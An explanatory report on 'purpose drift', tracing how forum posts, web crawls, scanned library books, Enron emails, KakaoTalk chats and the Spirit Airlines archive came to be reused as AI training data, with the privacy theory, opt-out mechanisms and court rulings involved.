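# Purpose drift: how data gathered for earlier services is reused to train AI models

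## What it means to reuse old data for training

Purpose drift is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was gathered for. Suppose that in 2009 a nurse with diabetes asks on a patients' forum how to time insulin around night shifts, and a few members reply. Some fifteen years later, without anyone asking the nurse's permission, a company trains a chatbot on a huge collection of web text that includes the thread. The chatbot answers a stranger's question about insulin and shift work slightly better as a result.

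Much of the text used to train today's language models was originally written and stored for other purposes. People wrote it to get an answer, sell a car or argue with a relative, and services stored it to attract visitors or deliver messages. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) describes a rule in European law against further processing of personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose.

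Function creep, an older and related term, refers to the gradual expansion of a system beyond what its makers built it to do. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. The change is imperceptible because it looks like a change in degree when it is a change in kind. Koops says function creep differs from innovation because people have not properly acknowledged the change as transformative, so the debate it calls for has not taken place.

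An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions treat function creep as an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that the risk exists wherever someone holds data. The forum's case lends this objection some support, since the thread was available for training only because the forum had kept it online.

Purpose drift is a change in what data is used for, and it can occur without function creep, which is a change in what a system is used for. The two often coincide, as when a shop that collected addresses for deliveries uses them to build customer profiles. But the diabetes forum could run today on the same software, with the same rules and members, while companies its owner has never dealt with train models on its old threads.

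### Contextual integrity and the forum post

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains more exactly what changed for the nurse. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than secrecy. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income loses no privacy, because the norms of renting provide for that flow. Describing a flow fully requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is the most familiar such condition, and others include confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity.

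| Parameter | The thread in 2009 | The thread as training text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The nurse | The nurse |
| Type of information | An illness, its treatment and a work schedule | The same, word for word |
| Sender | The nurse | The forum's owner, or whoever copied its pages |
| Recipient | Fellow patients and anyone who came across the thread | A developer and, indirectly, the users of its model |
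| Condition of transmission | Given freely in the hope of replies | Sold under a licence, or taken without notice |

Reusing the data for training changes the sender, the recipient and the condition under which it is shared, but not the subject or the type of information. Pointing out that anyone could already read the text therefore overlooks these changes. Nissenbaum makes the same point about court records, which contain the same facts in a courthouse file and on a website but are shared under very different conditions.

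A changed data flow is not necessarily wrong. Under Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a flow may conform to the norms of its setting, breach them, or fall into a gap that no norm covers. The forum thread is hard to classify as either a breach or a gap, because in 2009 there was arguably a norm that posts were for readers but hardly one about language models. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* argues that people would not have expected this kind of training before 2022.

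A breach of norms and a gap in them both call for weighing the interests at stake, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms but allows that many new flows may be highly beneficial. For a patients' forum, the setting's purposes could count for or against reuse. A chatbot that helps a night worker manage insulin does what the forum was for. But if members stop posting once they learn where their posts go, the forum suffers, much as medicine does when patients who fear disclosure lie to their doctors.

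The evidence suggests, on balance, that reusing old data for training breaches what people now expect. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted public data without the holders' explicit consent, though that question concerns ownership as much as privacy. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews to describe a "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw from training datasets if properly informed and given the choice. One interviewee had realised that all of her public writing, including research blogs, was now training data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes a comment from a user who had just found out about a platform's partnership with an AI company, after posts there had been used for training for two years. Comments like these show what people resent,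 but not how many people resent it.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply to language models than the table suggests. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls it "a distant ideal", partly because social norms are hard to define and partly because researchers often use the theory's terms but test only whether a model revealed something private.

### Three routes from an old service to a model

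Old data reaches a model when a company reuses what its own users gave it, when a holder sells or licenses data to a developer, or when an outsider copies publicly accessible data. The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* uses a slightly different classification, which Price (2025) reproduces in *Policy Paper*. It separates data developers collect directly from people and organisations from data they obtain through third parties, and puts scraping (automated copying from websites) in the second group, with openly licensed datasets. The classification also includes voluntary donation, which involves no drift if the donor gives the data for training.

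The five parameters do not handle reuse by the original company well. If the forum's owner trains a model on the forum's threads, the same company still holds the same posts, and only the use is new. Nissenbaum reports being "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need a sixth parameter for use, because a company can take over another and obtain data that the two could not lawfully have passed between them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) likewise finds that the legal idea of purpose does not map perfectly onto contextual integrity. Purpose drift can therefore occur without any information moving, and data still used for its original purpose can reach the wrong people.

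When one company sells or licenses data to another, the two make a contract. Privacy International gives the example of OpenAI's deal with the discussion site Reddit. The contract can limit what the buyer does with the data and give the seller grounds to complain, but the people who wrote the posts are usually not parties to it.

Outsiders can scrape data without any agreement. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping strips away the context of people's data, including when, why and with whom they shared it. They add that scrapers can evade responsibility, while firms that receive data under contract take on duties. Their best-known example is Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system.

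Clearview and OpenAI have both defended their scraping by saying that the data was publicly available. Solove and Hartzog reply that "public" can mean at least three things: that something is widely known, that an authority has designated a record for general use, or that something is not private. In the third sense, the defence assumes what it has to prove. The nurse's thread was public in the sense that strangers could open it, but few would have, and people rely on that obscurity when they decide what to post. Solove and Hartzog still do not want to ban scraping, because web search, journalism and much research depend on it. They expect any settlement to be an unpleasant compromise for both sides.

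Developers often use several of these routes at once. The forum's owner might train a model on the thread and also license it to a developer, while a copy is in Common Crawl, a public dataset of scraped web pages. Even if the nurse persuaded the owner to stop, the copy in Common Crawl would remain.

### How a model is trained

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the model a corpus, a vast body of text assembled as one dataset. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes an error, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts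 the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to reduce the error. The nurse's question goes through this process along with an enormous amount of other text.

Developers want old archives largely because newer models can learn from data that nobody has labelled. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this change for brain recordings. For older, single-task models, experts marked each segment "seizure" or "non-seizure", and could spend days reviewing recordings to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity. Newer models learn by filling in hidden stretches of unlabelled recordings, so developers can and do use datasets that researchers collected decades ago for clinical studies.

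In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer uses smaller sets of examples and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and behave in chosen ways. Reused data can enter at either stage. *Black Box Absorption* (2025) describes how material from users' exchanges with a model, once filtered and cleaned, may go into further training of an existing model or the pretraining corpus of a new one.

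### Why training differs from ordinary reuse

The developer of a general-purpose model mostly cannot say what it wants old data for, whereas a hospital that reuses admission records to plan its staffing can. Hanley and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can draft a love poem, edit a legal document and write computer code. The nurse's thread makes a tiny contribution to a system that does all of these. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. They also treat training a model and applying it as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose again.

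The thread's influence is also hard to locate. Someone who copies a file can later find and delete it. Training spreads what the model learns from the thread across countless small adjustments to its weights, mixed with the effects of everything else in the corpus, although models do sometimes store whole passages that users can extract. How to classify the trained model is unsettled. The OECD counts AI models as data because they encode information from their training material. But as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) observe in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the weights are not commonly considered personal data. The rules that govern a person's data may therefore stop applying once training is over.

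Once a model is trained, another organization can acquire it and use it for a different purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research. The researchers build a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech, and an insurer acquires it and uses it on callers to its telephone hotline. Applicants consent because the insurer would reject them if they refused. To prevent this, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose allowing developers to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The rule suits the hospital case, but applied literally to a chatbot trained on forum threads, recipes and court reports, it would make almost all of the chatbot's uses unlawful.

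### Whether learning patterns harms the author

A defender of training can reply that all this overstates what happens to the author, because showing a text to someone is a serious intrusion but learning from it is only a slight one. A supervisor who finds the 2009 thread and recognises the nurse has learned something about the nurse and may act on it. Training normally involves no such reader. The program adjusts some numbers, and what remains is mostly patterns that thousands of writers share, such as which words tend to appear near "insulin". On this view, a medical student who reads hundreds of such threads and becomes a better doctor has wronged none of the people who wrote them.

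This argument about exposure is fairly convincing, at least when the model does not reproduce the passage, but people object to more than exposure. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* notes that models trained on scraped text go on to compete, in part, with the people who wrote it, and they can do so without repeating a sentence. In the hospital example, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that both the recordings and the model are fully anonymous, so no patient is exposed, yet the insurer can still use the model against applicants who never gave the hospital anything. The defender may well be right about the nurse, but that does not settle what a company may build with the nurse's thread, or on whom it may use the result.

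## From search indexes and library scans to training text

AI developers got much of their text through crawling, a kind of copying that website owners had welcomed because it helped people find their pages. A crawler is a program that fetches a page and then the pages it links to. Search engines store these pages in an index, so that someone who types "insulin night shifts" gets a list of pages with those words. The diabetes forum gained readers this way in 2009. Pretraining needs the same kind of copy but doesn't send readers to the site. Libraries similarly lent books to Google for scanning so that people could search inside them, and the scans later became training text.

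### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and start-ups the kind of copy of the web that only large search companies then had. Roughly once a month, its crawler, CCBot, collects a few billion pages for a snapshot that anyone can download for free. Each snapshot is a sample of the web. CCBot takes more pages from sites that many others link to, and it skips pages that owners have asked it not to fetch.

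Common Crawl's archive keeps each page as the server sent it, with its menus and code, and offers a second set of files containing only the text. A developer downloads some snapshots, sorts the pages by language, deletes duplicates and applies quality filters, which favour some kinds of writing over others. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text that Common Crawl had gathered between 2016 and 2019 for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. Stefan Baack, a researcher at Mozilla, looked at 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on text from Common Crawl.

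The forum's owner has no role after CCBot fetches the thread. Common Crawl then publishes it, and a developer who has never visited the forum downloads it with the rest of the crawl.

### What robots.txt can refuse

A site owner can tell a crawler to stay away using robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, when some crawlers were overloading web servers. The file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that crawler should stay out of, so a few lines are enough to allow Google's search crawler, Googlebot, but refuse CCBot.

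Crawlers follow a website's robots.txt file voluntarily. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022 and warned that its rules do not control access. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files, comparing such a file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The file may have more legal force in the European Union, whose 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial text and data mining if they do so in a machine-readable way.

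Koster's robots.txt design suited search because site owners knew why search crawlers copied their pages and only had to decide where the crawlers could go. The original format has no way to allow indexing but refuse training. Owners have to know each crawler's name and infer from it how the copies will be used.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, measured how website owners were responding to the use of their text for AI training. The researchers sampled about 14,000 domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora built on Common Crawl. The sample combined the roughly 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus with 10,000 chosen at random. The researchers used old copies in the Internet Archive to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

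In the last year of that period, new robots.txt rules put about 5% of C4's tokens off limits, including 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Sites that refused any of the AI organisations in the study refused OpenAI in 91.5% of cases and Common Crawl in 83.4%, but often left out Google, Cohere and Meta. *Consent in Crisis* attributes the omission of smaller companies to administrators who did not know all the names or could not keep their lists current. Some files even named crawlers that did not exist. A company therefore cannot safely assume it has permission because a site's list leaves it out.

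Later figures suggest that the restrictions kept spreading. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. By May 2025, about 60% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Longpre's study sampled different kinds of site, so the 60% can't be read as a continuation of its figures. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites does suggest that a developer who respects every refusal ends up with a worse selection of news.

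Not every developer respects robots.txt. TollBit, which helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored it in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but the increase is plausible because developers have more to gain from ignoring refusals as more sites refuse.

Several newer schemes try to let site owners specify how their content may be used, as well as which crawlers may collect it. In September 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, introduced extra lines for robots.txt that separately allow or refuse search, use in AI answers, and AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a group that year to agree on a common vocabulary. Another scheme, Really Simple Licensing, lets owners attach terms such as a price. With any of these, the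 forum's owner could ask crawlers to use its pages for search but not for training. But a crawler can ignore the new lines as easily as the old ones, so Cloudflare also offers to block AI crawlers on its network.

### Google's search crawler and AI

The missing distinction matters most with Google, because few publishers can realistically refuse its crawler. A newspaper loses almost nothing by refusing CCBot, but refusing Googlebot can remove its articles from the search engine that many of its readers use to find them.

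In September 2023, Google introduced a partial opt-out for site owners called Google-Extended. It is a name that owners can list in robots.txt, not a separate crawler, and it controls how Google uses pages that its ordinary crawlers have already fetched. Blocking Google-Extended keeps a site's pages from being used to train future versions of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, and stops the Gemini app from drawing on them for its answers. Google says that blocking it does not affect search ranking.

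Google-Extended does not cover AI features inside Search, which Google treated as part of Search itself. These include AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the ordinary results. For years, publishers could keep their text out of the summaries only by blocking Googlebot altogether or by forbidding Google to show any preview of the text, which also removed the description under their ordinary links.

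Testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed how far the exception went. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, answered questions about a document on training data. Google had filtered out 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, including material from publishers who had opted out. A government lawyer asked whether the search division could still train on the opted-out data once it had the Gemini model, and Collins agreed that it could, for use in search. A publisher's refusal of AI training therefore covered only some of Google's products, though the testimony does not establish how much of the opted-out data the search division used.

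British regulators have gone furthest in separating the two uses. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained the power to impose rules on Google's search business after finding that Google had entrenched market power. In June 2026, the regulator used this power to make Google offer publishers a way out of AI Overviews that does not lower their position in search results. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend the controls worldwide. The order also requires Google to attribute publishers' content more clearly, according to *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026). By early November, the CMA had two requirements in force and was still considering responses on another about user choice, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*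 (Wraight, 2026).

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. It has since sent publishers a questionnaire to find out whether Google's new opt-out solves the problem, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026) gives 28 August as the deadline for replies and suggests that the replies may decide the matter.

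Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026. Within three weeks, French daily newspapers had complained to the national competition authority, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). In October, five publishers' groups took evidence from the launch to the European Commission. Fines in the Commission's investigation can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

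The publishers have reason to doubt that an opt-out is enough. A newspaper that withdraws from AI Overviews keeps its ranking, but Google can summarise the same event from a rival's report, and readers satisfied by the summary will visit neither paper. The opt-out is much more useful to a publisher with material nobody else has.

### Books lent for search

Google began scanning library books on a large scale in 2004, with Harvard, Stanford, Michigan, Oxford and the New York Public Library as its first partners. It photographed the pages, returned the books and gave the libraries copies of the scans. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text, made the books searchable. For books still in copyright, Google showed only short snippets around the search term.

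OCR often failed on faded or blurred print, and people taking an online security test transcribed some of the words it missed. In reCAPTCHA, which Luis von Ahn and colleagues launched in 2007, a website showed visitors two distorted words and asked them to type both to prove that they were human. The correct reading of one word was already known. The other word came from a scan that two OCR programs had read differently. If a visitor typed the known word correctly, reCAPTCHA counted their answer to the other as one vote. Each OCR program's reading counted as half a vote, and reCAPTCHA accepted a reading once it had two and a half votes.

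Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and used it to transcribe its book scans and old issues of *The New York Times*. It later showed people house numbers from Street View, its collection of street photographs, and then asked them to pick out objects in pictures. Google openly said that the answers helped to build machine learning datasets. Most people who typed them wanted to log in or buy a ticket. One of them, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, sued Google, alleging that it had obtained free labour by deception, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2016. Purpose drift here affected people's work as well as data, because Google used the answers people gave to pass a website's test as transcriptions.

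Harvard's scans became a training corpus in June 2025. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), the project's technical report, covers 1,075,899 volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard Library. The project team released the 983,004 volumes it judged to be in the public domain (no longer protected by copyright). These contain 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Microsoft and OpenAI funded the work with unrestricted gifts.

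Search tolerates scanning errors better than training does. Someone who searches a book for "Lavoisier" will usually find the right page even if the software misread the name once or twice and put the page number in the middle of a sentence. A model trained to predict the next token also learns from the stray page number. The Harvard team trained a classifier to label each line as, for instance, paragraph text, a running head, a page number or noise. A program then used the labels to rebuild continuous text for books in the most common languages. This repairs the layout but doesn't correct misread letters. The release therefore includes the original OCR text beside the processed version, with quality scores that let users leave out the worst scans.

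Users had to accept early-access terms that allowed only noncommercial use and barred them from passing the files on. Copyright places no such limits on books this old, so the restrictions come from contract. The project thanks Google Books in its acknowledgements for helping to retrieve the volumes and for having "cleared the way for their release", which suggests that a library may need the cooperation of the company that scanned its books to reuse the scans.

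This reuse was more careful than the reuse of Common Crawl. The holder of the books took part, and copyright did not prevent it. The authors had died long before anyone could have asked them about it. However, a model trained on their books may also pick up the attitudes in them.

### How courts justified the copying

Most of the books Google scanned were newer than Harvard's, and the Authors Guild, an association of American writers, sued Google in 2005. Google relied on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, which courts call transformative, does better on the first factor.

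In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google. Judge Pierre Leval reasoned that the search tool provided information about books, such as which ones contain a given phrase, and that copyright gives authors no monopoly on such information. Google had to copy whole books because a partial index would miss some matches. The court judged the copying by how much of each book it made available to the public. A snippet was about an eighth of a page, Google showed at most three for any search term, and it permanently withheld parts of every book. Nobody could piece together a useful substitute from the snippets, so authors would lose few sales.

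Ten years later, two judges in the same California district applied fair use to language models within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative", as Winters and Mechling (2025) report in *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for ‘Fair Use’ of Copyrighted Material*. The New York appeals court had used the same two words in 2014 about HathiTrust, a searchable library of scanned books. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites to keep as a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history.

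Meta also won *Kadrey v. Meta*, though Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model can produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if it copies no sentence from them. Alsup had rejected that idea and compared the authors' complaint to objecting to schoolchildren being taught to write well. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, a law firm's comparison of the rulings, identifies dilution and pirated sources as the two points on which the judges disagreed.

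According to the law firm MWE, Meta won because the authors had supplied no data linking the output of Llama, Meta's language model, to lost sales or licence fees. In a 2026 summary of the cases, the law professor Jorge Contreras blames the result on "poor lawyering". Both judges refused to count the fees that developers might have paid for training itself. Counting them would be circular, since authors can charge for a use only if the law already lets them forbid it.

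Lawyers expected the California appeals court to settle the disagreement. But *Bartz* settled, and according to Contreras, as of July 2026 nobody had appealed the fair use ruling in *Kadrey* ahead of a trial on other issues. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled on training instead, in a dispute that began before ChatGPT existed.

The dispute was over Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from public opinions. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages, graded by how well they answered it. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the passages they graded "great"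 were mostly the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a lower court's finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026). Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, but the judges found its use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026) because training was only a step towards a product that would do the same job as Westlaw.

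The same court had taken a different view of copying in April 2026, when it let the website UpCodes keep posting technical standards that governments had written into law. UpCodes showed the standards in full, but its purpose was to tell people what the law required. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law Fair Use Kicks In* recounts that the court was reviewing a refusal to order the standards taken down during the case, so it found only that UpCodes would probably win. Because few texts in a training corpus have become law, the ruling gives most developers little to rely on.

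### Whether the reasoning about search carries over to training

| Case | What the company copied | What its users received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Library books | Search results and snippets | Fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Bought and pirated books | New text from a chatbot | Fair use for training, but not for the pirated library |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Pirated books | New text from a language model | Fair use, for want of evidence of market harm |
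| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | Westlaw headnotes | Passages from public court opinions | Not fair use |

Part of the argument for Google Books applies well to AI training. Leval allowed Google to copy whole books because it mostly gave the public information about them, including counts of how often words had appeared over the years. Much of what a model learns is this kind of information. If the model never reproduces the text, its developer can say, as Google did, that the public never sees the complete copy. Whether the models reproduced the books was important in both California cases. Alsup noted that the authors did not claim that Anthropic's model, Claude, had reproduced their books, and in *Kadrey* the experts could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

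The market argument applies much less well to language models. Leval could argue that search helps readers find books without showing them enough to replace one. A language model, however, may answer the question that would have sent someone to the book. *Ross* shows that copying for search is not automatically fair. Ross's product was a search engine that displayed only public documents, but the company lost because it was selling a substitute for the service whose work it had copied.

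Developers can fairly argue that *Ross* was unusual. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "a decidedly niche application". The company set out to replace one competitor, whereas a general chatbot is not a substitute for any one novel. The Third Circuit also noted that the case did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect the court's reasoning to be tested in pending AI cases almost immediately. The most prominent of these are the combined suits against OpenAI in New York, whose plaintiffs include *The New York Times*. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), in which the technology industry association CCIA argues that training is fair use, still treated those suits as undecided in early November.

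Under current rulings, the Google Books precedent supports making the copy, but it does not justify every product a company builds with it. It most helps developers whose model neither repeats its sources nor draws customers away from them. It helps least with products such as AI Overviews, which answer a reader's question on the same page as the link to the source.

None of this would help the nurse much. A forum post has no sales to lose, and an American author must register a work with the Copyright Office before suing over it. Hardly anyone registers a question about insulin. Fair use also concerns the copying of an author's words, not whether a company may use what those words reveal about the author's health.

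## Email and private messages as training data

People who send an email or a chat message usually have one or two readers in mind, unlike the nurse on the diabetes forum, who was writing for strangers. Web crawlers cannot fetch these messages, but developers have obtained them in bulk from a government investigation in the United States, an app in South Korea and, in 2026, a bankrupt airline.

### The Enron emails

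Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting fraud came to light. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale electricity markets, collected the mailboxes of about 150 Enron employees, many of them senior managers, while investigating whether traders had manipulated prices in the western states. The employees had written the messages to do their jobs, and Enron had kept them on its servers for the same reason. The mailboxes also held family arrangements, gossip and job applications. In March 2003 FERC put them online so that the public could see the evidence. It took some messages down after Enron and its former employees complained.

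The online version was too unwieldy for research, so academics bought a copy. William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University, who has distributed the best-known version since 2004, says Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought it, but *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts had bought the emails for $10,000. Melinda Gervasio and others at the research institute SRI repaired the many damaged files for CALO, a project to build a software assistant for office workers, and Cohen posted about half a million messages without their attachments.

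Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang described the corpus in a 2004 paper. They began with 619,446 messages from 158 users and removed folders that were full of duplicates, which left 200,399 messages. They then tested whether a program could predict which folder an employee would file a message in. Other researchers used the emails to train spam filters or to map who talked to whom. Cohen knew of no other large public collection of real email, and he attributed this to privacy concerns.

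In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included the Enron emails in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus for training language models. They made up less than one gigabyte, but the Pile's other sources contained hardly any email. Developers used the Pile to train several openly available models, including GPT-NeoX and Pythia. The emails, which FERC had published as evidence about electricity prices, gave these models examples of how people write to their colleagues.

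Former employees kept finding information about themselves in the corpus. Cohen deleted messages at their request, stopped distributing the 2004, 2009 and 2011 versions, and asked researchers to replace their old copies, but he could not force them to. In 2013 the software company Nuix searched a larger version that included attachments and found more than 10,000 items with private details, including 60 with credit card numbers and 572 with Social Security or other national identity numbers. Nuix helped publish a cleaned version, but the original had already been circulating for years.

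Zimmer (2026) argues that the Enron corpus is an ancestor of today's training sets. The comparison works well for how people justified the reuse. Once FERC had published the emails, each later user could treat them as public, although FERC had only decided that they mattered to an investigation. Cohen reminded researchers that many of the people involved had nothing to do with the fraud. The comparison is weaker on scale, because a former Enron employee could write to Cohen and have a message removed, whereas hardly anyone can find out which of their messages are in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

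### Iruda and the KakaoTalk messages

Users of Science of Love, an app from the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab, handed over their conversations themselves, unlike the Enron employees, who lost control of their emails because of a scandal. To find out whether somebody liked them, users exported a chat from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service, and the app estimated the other person's affection from clues such as how quickly they replied.

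In December 2020, Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old female student on Facebook Messenger. About 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. According to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, the company had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages it had kept from some 600,000 users of Science of Love and an older app, TextAt. It had also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a database of possible replies. When someone wrote to Iruda, the trained model picked a reply from this database, so Iruda's answers were sentences that women had once sent to somebody else.

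This design explains both scandals that followed. Iruda told users it hated lesbians, and it made hostile remarks about disabled people and Black people. People had written such things in private, and nothing in the system reliably kept Iruda from repeating them to strangers. Iruda also gave out what looked like real names, addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab said its automatic filter had missed some names, and withdrew Iruda in January 2021.

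The commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, or about $93,000, in April 2021. Scatter Lab argued that its privacy policy mentioned the "development of new services" and that users had accepted the policy by logging in. The commission held that logging in was not explicit consent to this use, and that someone asking for relationship advice could not have foreseen that their messages would be used to train a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. The company had also posted 1,431 sentences from the chats on the code-sharing site GitHub, the commission found, and some of those sentences included first names and places.

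The reasoning was firm, but the penalty was small, at about one won for every 90 messages. Better consent from the app's users would not have been enough, because every chat had at least one other author, who had probably never heard of Science of Love and whose feelings the app was measuring.

### Google's purchase of the Spirit Airlines archive

Employers usually control work messages, unlike these private chats. Spirit, an American low-cost airline, entered bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. Its lawyers then looked for anything they could sell to help repay its creditors, including the airline's operating records.

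Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' records on 14 August 2026 with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with human-labelled data, came second with $7.5 million. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reviewed the list of assets attached to the sale agreement. The list covered emails from 80,000 accounts going back to 2018, Microsoft Teams chats, about 30 million lines of source code with the programmers' comments, and personnel records of 175,658 people, the oldest from 1986. Google told reporters that the data could help improve its products and AI models. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* reports that Google also said another company would first remove any personally identifiable information.

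In such a sale, American bankruptcy law protects customers' data more than employees' data. In 2000 the failed toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it, and Congress tightened the rules in 2005. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on customers' details, the company can generally sell them only in keeping with that policy, or with a judge's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to report. Section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code governs the ombudsman, whose work includes telling the judge what privacy consumers might lose and which alternatives would reduce that loss. But the Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers only what people give a company to obtain goods or services for personal or household use, so it excludes employees' payslips and emails.

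The ombudsman in the Spirit case credited the two companies with "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reports that she recommended approval from the consumers' point of view but did not assess the risks to employees or third parties. The original agreement had already excluded Spirit's 97.5 million customer profiles and its recorded customer calls, so her remit covered the people with the least at stake. Lawyers at Patterson Belknap argue in Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks* that the sale exposed a gap in the Code, particularly regarding employees.

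The Association of Flight Attendants came across the planned auction in the bankruptcy filings, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*, and its complaint delayed the sale. The union told the court that the contract's privacy terms were about consumers while "its payload is disproportionately employee-facing". It wanted employees' identifying details removed, but Hong (2026) points out in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that it did not ask the judge to stop the sale or undo the auction. The union's president, Sara Nelson, added that Spirit still owed flight attendants for unused holiday and sick leave.

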